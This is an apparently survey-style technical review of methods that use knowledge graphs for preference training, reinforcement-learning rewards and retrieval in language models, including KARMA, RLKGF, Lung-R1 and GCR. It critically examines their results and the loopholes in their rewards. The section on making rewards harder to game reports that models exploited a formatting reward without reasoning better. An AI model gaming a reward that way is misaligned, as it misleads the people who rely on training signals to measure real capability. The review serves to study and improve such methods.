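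Removing the knowledge set lowered BLEU-1 on the cloud questions from 22.56 to 16.12, and removing the style set lowered it to 17.57. Removing the graph from both the prompt and the pairs lowered it to 15.09. The full method's score of 22.56 is higher than its score in the main comparison, where its figures match those for the version without the weights $\mu_i$. In a test of general knowledge in Chinese, the trained model kept its level in politics, history and economics but declined noticeably in medicine.

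Other projects have a model do the ranking. *KG-Infused RAG* (2025) generates several graph-based additions to the material for a question, and GPT-4o-mini picks the best and worst for a DPO pair. In *MuCAL*, Song and Gardent (2025) rank texts from three language models by how well they match a given set of triples, which is what "alignment" means in their paper. DPO on their pairs generalised better to unfamiliar datasets than ordinary instruction training. Both approaches judge the actual answers, but a text that matches the graph perfectly also repeats the graph's errors.

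### KARMA: alternative paths as candidates

KARMA, published in July 2026, builds its rejected answers from other paths that exist in the graph, so it does not need to invent false triples. Choi, Jeong and Park (2026), in *KARMA*, start with two entities and a fixed sequence of relations, and collect every path between them that follows the sequence. They score each path by how often its intermediate entities recur in the collection:

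$$\text{score}(\text{path}) = \sum_{e \in \text{path}} \text{freq}(e)$$

where $\text{freq}(e)$ is the number of collected paths that contain the entity $e$. The program takes up to four paths in order of score, skipping any that overlap too much with those already taken. The highest-scoring path becomes the chosen answer and the others become rejected ones. All four go into the same template, so only the intermediate entities differ.

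Suppose a small graph links Marie Curie to research on radioactivity through a city where she lived and an institute there. Three paths run through Paris, each with a different institute, and one runs through Warsaw. Scoring by recurrence gives each Paris path 3 + 1 = 4 and the Warsaw path 1 + 1 = 2. A Paris path is therefore chosen and the Warsaw path rejected, even though both are true. Recurrence favours well-connected entities, which may be well connected only because people have studied them more.

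The paper gives a similar example in which four candidate paths link an artery to a signalling pathway through migraine, a drug and a gene, differing only in the drug. The chosen path uses ergotamine, and the rejected ones use cyproheptadine, methylergometrine and cyclobenzaprine. Every candidate follows links in the graph, so none is false by the graph's evidence. The ranking reflects relative support, and Choi and colleagues state that recurrence does not guarantee correctness and that a rejected path may be valid.

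### Applying the loss to the entities

Because the candidates differ in so few words, KARMA applies its preference loss only to the entities that vary, an approach called slot-parallel alignment. For each such position, or slot, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = \Big(\Delta(e_w) - \Delta(e_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

averaged over slots and rejected candidates. Here $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the chosen and rejected entities, and $\Delta$ is the change in an entity's average log-probability per token since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this one rises again once the margin passes 5, so training has a stopping point.

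As with DPO, the margin can grow while the chosen entity becomes less likely. A second term, weighted 0.5, therefore rewards a high probability for the chosen entity. A third, weighted 0.1, trains the model to predict the shared template.

Choi and colleagues are only partly right that DPO wastes much of its signal on shared words. Shared words before the first difference have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of DPO's margin, but those after it do not cancel because they follow different text. Choi and colleagues found that DPO's loss was about as sensitive to each template word as to each entity word, while KARMA's was 2.18 times as sensitive to chosen entities as to template words.

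### KARMA's results

The researchers generated a million training examples in each of three fields and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set separately. The model had no access to the graph during testing. The scores are accuracies averaged over five runs:

| Test | Before training | SFT on public data | SFT on KARMA's chosen answers | KARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.362 | 0.434 | 0.273 | 0.541 |
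| PubMedQA | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.229 | 0.522 |
| MMLU-Bio | 0.505 | 0.571 | 0.381 | 0.702 |
| MMLU-Pro-Bio | 0.230 | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.532 |
| GPQA-Bio | 0.700 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.451 | 0.701 |
| MMLU-Pro-CS | 0.195 | 0.243 | 0.180 | 0.256 |
| CSBench | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.372 | 0.495 |
| MMLU-Chem | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.373 | 0.630 |
| MMLU-Pro-Chem | 0.148 | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
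| GPQA-Chem | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.204 |

KARMA improved on the original model in ten of the eleven tests. The exception was GPQA-Bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, where accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.667.

SFT on the same chosen answers lowered the score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, from 0.362 to 0.273. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to training on a million answers written from a small set of templates, which teaches the model to repeat a format and may make it forget other things. The format probably accounts for part of the drop. The SFT model scored 0.229 on PubMedQA, where random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33 if they were equally common. This suggests that many of its responses did not give a usable answer.

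The biomedical gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the loss weights using scores on three of the tests they report: MedQA, PubMedQA and MMLU-Pro-Bio. The model trained with the chosen weights averaged 0.532 on these tests, compared with 0.368 for the original model. Only 14 of the 27 weight combinations they tried scored higher than the original model, and setting all three weights to 1 gave an average of 0.299. They used the chosen weights for computer science and chemistry without further tuning, so those results are a fairer test. The gains there are mostly smaller, though MMLU-Chem rose by 13 points.

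In those two fields, the graph's entities are research papers and its relations are citations, so a four-hop path records which papers cite which. The training text may contain useful terms from the papers, but the links contain no facts about chemistry. The improvement in chemistry is therefore weak evidence that the model learned chemical facts from the graph.

### What the ablations and the judge add

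To test the ranking by recurrence, Choi and colleagues replaced it with random selection of paths. The average score over the five biomedical tests fell from 0.593 to 0.428, below the original model's 0.462. The ranking matters, although the comparison uses loss weights they had tuned for the full method.

The slot-level loss matters less in chemistry than in computer science. Plain DPO on KARMA's data raised MMLU-Chem from 0.500 to 0.607, compared with 0.630 for the full method. TDPO, which adds a token-level penalty, reached 0.616. In computer science, DPO barely changed the original scores, and KARMA beat or equalled TDPO on every test. In these comparisons, DPO and TDPO had one rejected answer per prompt, while KARMA had several. A fairer comparison, using Llama-3.2-3B on the chemistry tests, gave TDPO and KARMA the same number of candidates. The average score rose from 0.271 before training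 to 0.295 with TDPO and 0.339 with KARMA.

The researchers also showed GPT-4 the four candidates from each of 10,000 collections, without their labels, and asked it to pick the most plausible. It picked KARMA's chosen path 74.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. In 80.1% of the disagreements, the two paths shared one or two of their three intermediate entities. One pair differed only in whether the path reached hypertension through hydroflumethiazide or furosemide, and doctors use both drugs to treat it. GPT-4 was not a reliable judge either, since in 40.9% of the disagreements its explanation mentioned an entity from a candidate it had not picked.

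The agreement is evidence that recurrence correlates with plausibility, at least as judged by GPT-4. However, recurrence and GPT-4 may both favour well-known entities, and the study tested which path was best without checking whether the others were false. Nobody has reported how many of KARMA's rejected answers are true.

### PKG-DPO: physical constraints in the loss

Some answers are wrong because they break a physical law or a safety limit, and a graph can store such limits alongside ordinary triples. Kulkarni, Sawa and colleagues (2025), in *PKG-DPO*, built a graph about welding with 156 entities, 423 relationships and 15 core constraints. One relation gives the range of current for a type of arc welding as 5 to 500 amperes, so an answer that recommends 700 amperes is a violation. Another rule says that efficiency cannot exceed 100%. The graph also includes the formula

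$$\text{heat input} = \frac{\text{current} \times \text{voltage} \times \text{efficiency}}{\text{travel speed}}$$

At 150 amperes, 12 volts, 70% efficiency and 3 millimetres per second, the heat input is 420 joules per millimetre. A program can therefore check an answer that gives all five numbers.

The constraints do not by themselves decide which answer is rejected. Welding and metallurgy experts validated more than 10,000 preference pairs, and the graph then added a list of violations and a consistency score to each answer. The training loss combines DPO with a penalty:

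$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO} + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda_1 V(y) + \lambda_2(1-C(y)) + \lambda_3(1-R(y))\big]$$

$V(y)$ adds up the violations in answer $y$, weighted by severity. $C(y)$ is the share of the answer's entities that appear in the graph, and $R(y)$ is the average confidence of its reasoning paths. For a fixed answer in the dataset, these three quantities don't depend on the model's weights, so they provide no gradient for training. They could affect the model if the penalty served as a reward for newly generated answers, or if the scores weighted the DPO pairs, but the paper describes neither.

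Kulkarni and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and compared several versions:

| Method | Answers with a violation | Answers with a critical violation | Accuracy of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.4% | 8.7% | 35.8% |
| DPO with rules applied afterwards | 18.2% | 6.3% | 41.2% |
| DPO with the graph but no physical constraints | 7.6% | 1.2% | 65.4% |
| PKG-DPO | 6.3% | 1.4% | 73.1% |

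Most of the reduction in violations came with the graph, before the physical constraints were added. The paper's headline figure of 17% fewer violations refers to the further fall from 7.6% to 6.3%. Critical violations rose slightly. The evaluation also used the graph to check for violations, so it would miss any error that the graph does not cover. The paper gives no margins of error.

The paper's three example pairs differ more in detail than in physical validity. In one, the rejected answer correctly says that argon gives a stable arc because it is easier to ionise than helium, while the preferred answer gives the ionisation energies of both gases. Pairs like this teach a model to supply figures, and a model that has not learned the correct figures may generate false ones, as happened when Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents.

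## A knowledge graph as the reward in reinforcement learning

A knowledge graph can be used to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than to build preference pairs. A program scores the model's answer against the graph, and this score replaces the one from a reward model trained on human preferences. The program might measure how closely the graph links the answer to the question, how many entities from a known path appear in the model's reasoning, or how many of its claims match triples in the graph. Most of this work is in medicine, where large graphs exist and expert labels are expensive. The trained models improved, but in three studies that reported results after each stage of training, most of the gain came from SFT or from rewarding the right final answer, and less came from the graph-based part of the reward.

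### Scoring a diagnosis by its links to symptoms

In *RLKGF* (reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback), Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to pick a diagnosis from a list, given a patient's symptoms. The graph has only one kind of triple, (disease, causes, symptom). For each patient, a program extracts a subgraph containing the patient's symptoms, every disease linked to them, and those diseases' other symptoms. It then scores each disease in two ways.

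One score comes from a random walk with restart. A walker starts at one of the patient's symptoms and at each step either follows a random link, with probability $c$, or jumps back to the start. In the long run, the share of time spent at each entity satisfies

$$w = c\,\tilde{A}\,w + (1-c)\,e$$

where $w$ lists those shares, $\tilde{A}$ holds the probabilities of moving between linked entities, and $e$ is 1 for the starting symptom and 0 for everything else. Yan and colleagues set $c = 0.7$.

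Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough. In a tiny graph, influenza causes both, while gastroenteritis causes fever and vomiting. If all links count equally, the walks give:

| Disease | Walk from fever | Walk from cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.206 | 0.345 | 0.551 |
| Gastroenteritis | 0.206 | 0.067 | 0.273 |

Fever doesn't favour influenza or gastroenteritis, so the cough determines which one ranks higher. Gastroenteritis still gets a little credit from the cough, because the walker can go from cough to influenza, then to fever, and then to gastroenteritis.

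The other score uses a graph convolutional network, a neural network that represents each entity as a list of numbers and mixes in the numbers of its neighbours. A disease scores well if its list resembles those of the patient's symptoms. The program rescales both scores so that each adds up to one across the diseases, and the reward for naming a disease is

$$R = \mu R_s + (1-\mu) R_p$$

where $R_s$ is the similarity score and $R_p$ is the random-walk score. A small fixed $\mu$ worked best, so the walk dominates. Removing either score cost between 1.5 and 2.7 points of accuracy on average on each of three public datasets. The model then trains on this reward with PPO.

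### Comparison with AI feedback

Yan and colleagues mainly compared graph feedback with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a reward model learned from GPT-4o-mini's choices between answers. They trained seven models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on four Chinese datasets, each covering 4 to 20 diseases. They built one of the datasets, MED-D, from unpublished hospital records, so the models could not have seen it in pretraining. They report that graph feedback beat AI feedback by an average of 5.67 points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY, 8.38 on MZ and 1.21 on MED-D, although the individual results for MED-D average 2.12.

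On both DXY and MZ, one model accounts for about half of graph feedback's average advantage over AI feedback. On DXY, AI feedback lowered the accuracy of Qwen1.5-4B from 0.400 to 0.314, while graph feedback raised it to 0.689. The average advantage falls to 6.3 points on DXY without that model, and to 4.9 points on MZ without the smallest model. GPT-4o-mini was also a poor judge for this task, since its own accuracy on DXY was only 0.426. Two larger open models were not consistently better judges.

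Qwen2.5-3B was the most accurate of the seven models after training. The table compares it with the graph alone, which means simply picking the disease with the highest graph score:

| Method | GMD | DXY | MZ | MED-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph alone | 0.791 | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Untrained model | 0.636 | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| AI feedback | 0.672 | 0.654 | 0.547 | 0.360 |
| RLKGF | 0.711 | 0.731 | 0.627 | 0.380 |
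| SFT on the diagnoses | 0.755 | 0.495 | 0.425 | 0.482 |
| Untrained model with triples in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.467 |

### What training adds when the graph alone does better

The graph alone was more accurate than the trained model on all four datasets, and on MED-D it was right more than twice as often. The graph is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs only a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. MED-D has the most diseases, and its patients have 17.6 symptoms on average, compared with about five in the other datasets. Yan and colleagues suggest that the graph scores of different diseases move closer together as the list of diseases grows, which would give the model a weaker signal to learn from.

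Training could still be worthwhile if the model has to handle free text, work without a graph, or diagnose patients unlike those in the training data. The experiments provide little evidence on free text, because the public datasets contain only symptom lists, which the researchers inserted into a template. The evidence on new patients is better. After RLKGF training on GMD, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.612 on DXY, compared with 0.453 before training and 0.368 after SFT on GMD, so something it learned from the graph reward carried over to another dataset. Combining training with triples in the prompt raised the score on GMD to 0.749, better than either alone but still below the graph's 0.791.

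These results depend on a nearly complete graph. When Yan and colleagues used a graph built elsewhere, which had only 53% of the disease–symptom links in DXY, accuracy fell to 0.524. With the complete graph, accuracy was 0.825 for the graph alone and 0.731 for the best trained model. The complete graph appears to take its links from the same patient records as the questions. If so, doctors' diagnoses shaped the reward after all, and the graph's own accuracy may be inflated.

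### Questions written from paths

RLKGF rewards the model only for the disease it names. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) also rewards the reasoning that leads to the answer. Each of its training questions comes from a path in a graph based on UMLS, so a program can list in advance the entities that the reasoning might mention.

The method for writing questions comes from *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025). A program starts at an entity, favouring ones it has used less often, and follows random links without revisiting any entity. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into a short patient history with a four-option multiple-choice question. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses the path to write out the reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B must then both confirm that the answer follows from the path and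 that the path supports every claim in the reasoning.

The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions in 15 disease categories. Each category has 100 two-hop questions, 100 three-hop, 30 four-hop and 15 five-hop. Dedhia and colleagues found that paths of more than three hops often run through weak or meaningless links, so they used at most three hops for training and kept a small set of longer paths for the test. They graded each question's difficulty by how often QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered it correctly in 16 tries.

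A path may not contain the correct answer to its question. One path in ICD-Bench runs from a rare lung disease to pulmonary hypertension and then to nitric oxide, a treatment. The correct option is sildenafil, a different treatment. A model can therefore reason well without mentioning the last entity on the path.

### The path reward

Kansal and Jha first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 19,660 questions with written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on another 5,000. The GRPO reward adds a score for the final answer to a score for the reasoning:

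$$R = R_{bin} + R_{path}, \qquad R_{bin} = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{path} = \phi \cdot \min\big(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{at least two entities named}],\; 1.5\big)$$

Coverage is the share of the path's entities that appear in the model's reasoning, and $\phi$ is a factor that lowers the score of repetitive text. The project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* describes the check as "we just compare tokens".

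The reward can rank a wrong answer above a right one. These are the totals for a three-hop path, which has four entities, if the text is not repetitive:

| Final answer | Entities named | $R_{bin}$ | $R_{path}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | 4 of 4 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 1 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Right | None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0 | −1 |

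GRPO can magnify such a mistake. Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question, in which case the GRPO formula gives the answer with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between their rewards. If a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a right one gets 0.1, training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as it would if the difference were much larger. On a three-hop path, a wrong answer can get the higher reward only when the right answer names at most one of the four entities. This is probably uncommon, because the patient history usually mentions some of them.

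A more general weakness is that the check ignores the claims made about the entities. In the Curie example, "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw, and Warsaw is not the capital of Poland" would have full coverage. In a medical answer, "aspirin causes headaches" would count as much as "aspirin treats headaches". The penalty for a wrong final answer discourages some false claims, but a model can choose the right option after faulty reasoning.

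### Results on longer paths

The comparison model, trained on all 24,660 questions with SFT alone, scored 75.95% on ICD-Bench, compared with 83.62% for the model trained with SFT and then GRPO. On the hardest of five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 48.93% to 56.75%. Shuffling the wrong options lowered the GRPO model's overall score by only 1.17 points, so its accuracy depended little on their order.

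The GRPO model improved most over the SFT model on questions with longer paths than any in training. It scored 7.5 points higher on four-hop questions and 11.1 points higher on five-hop questions, where it reached 89.33%. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the path reward taught the model to combine facts.

There are reasons to doubt that interpretation. The 89.33% score represents 201 correct answers to 225 five-hop questions, with a margin of error of about four points either way. More importantly, it was the model's highest score at any path length. If each hop were a separate step that could go wrong, accuracy should fall as paths get longer, so these questions may not need all five steps. One question is about a teenager with a bone cancer who needs help with nutrition, and the answer depends on the danger of anabolic steroids in pregnancy. The path behind the question passes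 through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug, but the trained model answered correctly without mentioning either.

An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version separates the effects of the different rewards:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.98% |
| SFT | 70.86% |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding right answers | 79.46% |
| SFT, then GRPO mainly penalising wrong answers | 79.54% |
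| SFT, then GRPO with the path reward alone | 79.29% |
| Path reward plus reward for right answers | 68.03% |
| Path reward plus penalty for wrong answers | 82.20% |
| Path reward, reward for right answers and two others | 55.21% |

Most of the improvement from GRPO came without the graph. Penalising wrong answers raised accuracy by 8.7 points over SFT, and the path reward added another 2.7. The path reward and the reward for right answers each gave about 79% on their own but only 68% together, which suggests that training is unstable and that the 2.7-point gain could partly be chance. When the researchers skipped SFT, the path reward did worse than rewarding right answers alone at all three sizes of training set.

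### The comparison with larger models

Kansal and Jha also report that their model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, and that its lead was clearest on long paths. However, the same process generated the training and test questions from the same graph, and only their model had been trained on thousands of such questions.

Memorised facts probably do not explain the result. The researchers excluded exact test paths from training but allowed shorter overlaps, and most test questions share at least one triple with a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions that share none and 78.4% on those that share a chain of three. But the model could have learned what kind of option tends to be correct in questions written this way. The study included no medical test from outside the graph, so it is stronger evidence that a small model can master this type of question than that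 the model knows more medicine than the larger ones.

### Making the reward harder to game

One reward that Kansal and Jha tried and dropped was meant to encourage orderly thinking. It gave half its points for any reasoning longer than 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". They report that models often exploited it without reasoning any better.

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, a later study from the same group, Stephen and Jha (2026) changed the path reward. They give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and add the path score, capped at 0.8, only if the answer is right. A right answer that names none of the path's entities now ranks above a wrong answer that names them all, which was not the case before. They also subtract up to one point from overlong answers, because a model could otherwise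 mention the path's entities by accident. The check still compares words, so it still misses relations and negation.

Their graph came from a single neuroscience textbook. One language model extracted the triples, and two others had to agree that each was correct. On questions of three to five hops, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 78.1% before training, 87.3% after SFT and 89.5% after GRPO. Here accuracy did fall with path length, from 90.7% at three hops to 88.0% at five. The study has no version trained only on whether its answers were right, so it is unknown how much of the 2.2-point gain from GRPO is due to the path score. The final model also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro (84.8%), but again on questions from its own graph.

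*Explore-on-Graph* (2026) rewards reasoning for the share of the correct path's triples that it matches in full, so naming the right entities with the wrong relation earns nothing. *RANGER* (2026) trains an agent to find its way through a graph and uses a language model to judge whether a path supports the fact in question. This can catch paths that connect two entities without explaining anything, but it brings back the judge's errors. *KG-Hopper* (2026) rewards a model each time it queries the graph, but caps the total reward so that the model does not make needless queries to earn more.

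### Lung-R1: checking claims as well as the diagnosis

Lung-R1, a model for diagnosing lung disease, uses the graph to check whole claims. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph with 59,038 entities and 164,308 links from clinical guidelines, examination materials and other sources. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 11,578 questions generated from the graph and 3,569 patient records, all with written reasoning. They then trained the models with GRPO on the reward

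$$R = 0.50\,R_{dx} + 0.25\,R_{graph} + 0.25\,R_{path}$$

$R_{dx}$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how well the diagnosis agrees with the reference, divided by five. $R_{graph}$ is the share of medical claims in the reasoning that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. $R_{path}$ is the share of reasoning steps that use a valid relation in the right direction, so it would penalise "headache treats aspirin".

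Suppose a response has a diagnosis score of 4, eight claims, and four steps. The graph fully supports five of the claims and partly supports two, and three of the steps are valid. Then $R_{dx}$ is 0.8, $R_{graph}$ is (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75, and $R_{path}$ is 0.75, for a total of 0.775.

This reward also has loopholes. A completely wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning earns 0.5, the same as a perfect diagnosis with no supported reasoning. Because the graph scores are proportions, a response with one safe claim and one valid step gets full marks on both, so the reward encourages saying less, as other factuality scores do.

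Zeng and colleagues compared 20 systems on 250 multiple-choice questions, 250 open questions and 300 patient records. Five language models graded the open answers and diagnoses from 0 to 5, and their grades agreed well with those of physicians. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter Lung-R1 with the best result from any other developer's system:

| Test | Lung-R1 14B | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
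| Multiple choice | 67.6% | 67.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Open questions | 4.416 | 4.396 (Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Diagnosis from records | 4.358 | 4.211 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The multiple-choice lead amounts to one question. The lead in diagnosis is larger, but hardly any of it comes from the graph-based reward. SFT raised the original Qwen2.5-14B's diagnosis score from 3.7709 to 4.3575, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 4.3583. Reinforcement learning helped more on open questions, where it raised the score from 4.298 to 4.416. The reward also requires a reference diagnosis for each patient record, so unlike RLKGF, this method still needs labels from doctors.

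### Learning to judge paths without learning to diagnose

In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to recognise good paths through a medical graph also diagnoses patients better. They used three models and notes from intensive care. Starting from the medical findings in each note, they followed up to two links in a UMLS-based graph and labelled a path as correct if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses. In the main task, the model was given a note and ten paths and had to pick the correct one.

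The best training methods made the models much better at this. The researchers then asked the same models to write out the patients' diagnoses. Both columns give word overlap (ROUGE-L) on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Training on paths | Picking a path | Writing diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.79 | 21.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT and GRPO | 84.96 | 12.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.66 | 5.73 |
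| Qwen3-8B | Explanations and GRPO | 76.91 | 15.93 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 26.09 | 22.50 |
| Gemma-7B | Explanations and GRPO | 84.41 | 22.17 |

"Explanations" means the model also learned from a stronger model's written reasons for preferring a path. Qwen2.5-7B's score for picking paths more than quadrupled, but its diagnoses became much worse. Gemma-7B's diagnoses barely changed. Qwen3-8B improved, but it may have had to learn the expected format first, since its initial scores on both tasks were very low. It scored 22.19 after SFT directly on diagnoses, well above the 15.93 it reached after training on paths.

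Even the skill of judging paths was narrow. After SFT on choosing among ten paths, Qwen2.5-7B's score for choosing between two fell from 78.50 to 33.31. Results were better on diagnosis questions from MedQA, where the best path-trained version of each model gained about one point for Qwen2.5-7B, 13 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-7B. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because the researchers report only the best of several versions. Khatwani and colleagues conclude that skill at judging paths does not necessarily improve diagnosis. Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms, but it scores the models the same way before and after training.

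Kansal and Jha reply that the training lacked a curriculum that builds from single facts to combinations of facts, and that their method overcomes the problem. This has some support, since Dedhia and colleagues found that SFT on their graph-based questions also improved results on medical tests from other sources. But Kansal and Jha tested their model only on multiple-choice questions from the graph it had trained on, not on patient notes, so they have not answered the objection.

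Lung-R1 offers a more direct test, because Zeng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on the graph questions alone. Its score on open questions rose from 3.660 to 4.084, but its score for diagnosing patients from their records fell from 3.701 to 3.495. Training on patient records alone, with reasoning tied to the graph, raised the diagnosis score to 4.263. Training on both raised it to 4.347, so the graph questions helped with diagnosis only when combined with patient records.

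## Supplying graph facts when the model answers

Developers can leave facts in a knowledge graph and look them up for each question instead of training the language model on them. A program finds the relevant triples and puts them in the prompt as text, and the model answers from them. Correcting a fact then only requires editing the graph. The basic version doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot cause forgetting, but most of the stronger versions train some part of the system, often with preference pairs or reinforcement learning. On a benchmark with carefully checked answers, three graph systems raised GPT-4o's accuracy by five to six points. Giving the model exactly the right facts raised its accuracy by 31 points, so the main difficulty is finding those facts.

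### From question to answer

The question "Of which country is Marie Curie's birthplace the capital?" passes through four steps, and each can fail:

| Step | Intended result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Link the entity | The physicist Marie Curie | The British charity named after her |
| Retrieve triples | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, capital of, Poland) | Only the birthplace, because the question doesn't mention Warsaw |
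| Write them as text | Two short sentences | The two facts buried among dozens about her prizes and students |
| Answer | Poland | France, from the model's own memory |

The final score may hide some of these failures, because the model can still answer "Poland" from parametric knowledge.

The simplest method, one-shot retrieval, picks triples by their similarity to the question, as KnowPAT does. Because the question doesn't mention Warsaw, every triple that links a capital to its country looks about equally relevant. Searching whole paths that start at Marie Curie solves this, but it also retrieves paths such as the one from her workplace in Paris to France.

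### Step-by-step search and planned paths

Think-on-Graph (ToG) has the model explore the graph one relation at a time. It shows the model the relations that start at Marie Curie, the model picks "born in", and the graph returns Warsaw. The model then picks "capital of" from Warsaw's relations. The model never has to guess what the graph contains, but each question takes several model calls, and a wrong choice early on can lead to Paris instead of Warsaw.

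In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a fine-tuned model first plans a sequence of relations, here "born in" followed by "capital of", and a program then finds the paths that match. The plan doesn't need to mention Warsaw, but it must use the graph's own relation names. If the graph stores the fact as (Poland, has capital, Warsaw), a plan containing "capital of" matches no path.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, compared these approaches with their own method, GCR. They used WebQSP, a set of mostly one- and two-hop questions about Freebase, a general-purpose graph that closed in 2016. A question counts as a hit if at least one correct answer appears in the output:

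| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Seconds per question | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 11.6 | 7,069 | 16.14 | 75.1% |
| One-shot retrieval, best of three | 1 | 330 | 1.77 | 79.0% |
| RoG | 2 | 521 | 2.60 | 85.7% |
| GNN-RAG | 1 | 414 | 1.52 | 85.7% |
| GCR | 2 | 231 | 3.60 | 92.6% |

GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network to pick likely answers and then extracts the paths that lead to them. ToG was the slowest and least accurate method in this comparison, but it relies on prompts alone, while RoG and GCR use models fine-tuned on such questions. ToG's accuracy also depends heavily on the model that explores the graph. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), whose questions need up to four hops, ToG scored 68.5% with GPT-4 and 57.6% with ChatGPT, while RoG scored 62.6%.

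### Decoding restricted to paths in the graph

GCR stops the model from writing a path that the graph doesn't contain. A program collects every path of up to two hops from the question's entities and stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. As the model writes a path $w$, it can use only tokens that keep it on some branch:

$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i})\; C(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

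Here $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far begin a stored path and 0 otherwise. Once the model has written "Marie Curie → born in →", the only stored continuation is "Warsaw", so "Paris" has probability 0 even if the model would otherwise have assigned it a higher probability than "Warsaw".

The restriction applies only to the path, not to the proposed answer the model writes after it. A larger general model then reads ten paths with their proposed answers and gives the final answer. The restriction also doesn't ensure that a path is relevant. It allows "Marie Curie → worked in → Paris → capital of → France", which is in the graph but answers a different question.

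Luo and colleagues describe the result as zero hallucination, meaning that every path exists in the graph. Among correctly answered questions, 100% of paths were in the graph. Without the restriction, only 48.1% were on CWQ, although the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. In one case, the unrestricted model gave Tampa as the birthplace of the American footballer JaMarcus Russell in its path, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. The restriction mainly made the stated reasoning match the graph on CWQ, but it also improved the answers on WebQSP.

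Fine-tuning the path-finding model mattered more than its size. A fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 87.5% on WebQSP, while a model with 70 billion parameters reached 38.5% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned path-finder also worked with graphs it was not trained on. It raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79% to 85% on common-sense questions with a graph of everyday knowledge, but only from 64% to 66% on medical exam questions with a medical graph.

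### Graph embeddings as input

Another method gives the model embeddings (numbers that represent the entity) instead of text. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (Nishat, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) calls its version ALIGNed-LLM. "Aligning" here means converting the graph's embeddings into a form the language model can take as input.

The embeddings come from TransE, which gives every entity and relation a list of numbers such that, for each true triple,

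$$\text{head} + \text{relation} \approx \text{tail}$$

If each list had only two numbers, Marie Curie might be (1, 2) and "born in" might be (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1), so training would place Warsaw close to that point. The real lists have 512 or 1,024 numbers. A small trainable layer converts Marie Curie's list into the format of the model's token representations, and the model reads the result alongside the question. The developers first train this layer with the language model frozen, then train it together with the model's output layer.

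The comparison models were fine-tuned on the same questions and answers, without the embeddings. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Dataset | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata questions | 65.7% → 66.4% | 22.1% → 60.5% | 53.9% → 65.2% |
| YAGO questions | 29.6% → 31.3% | 0.0% → 13.4% | 25.3% → 30.1% |
| Mintaka | 57.6% → 63.0% | 55.2% → 56.8% | 38.9% → 40.2% |
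| Company ownership | 64.8% → 71.3% | 38.0% → 48.8% | 76.6% → 90.1% |

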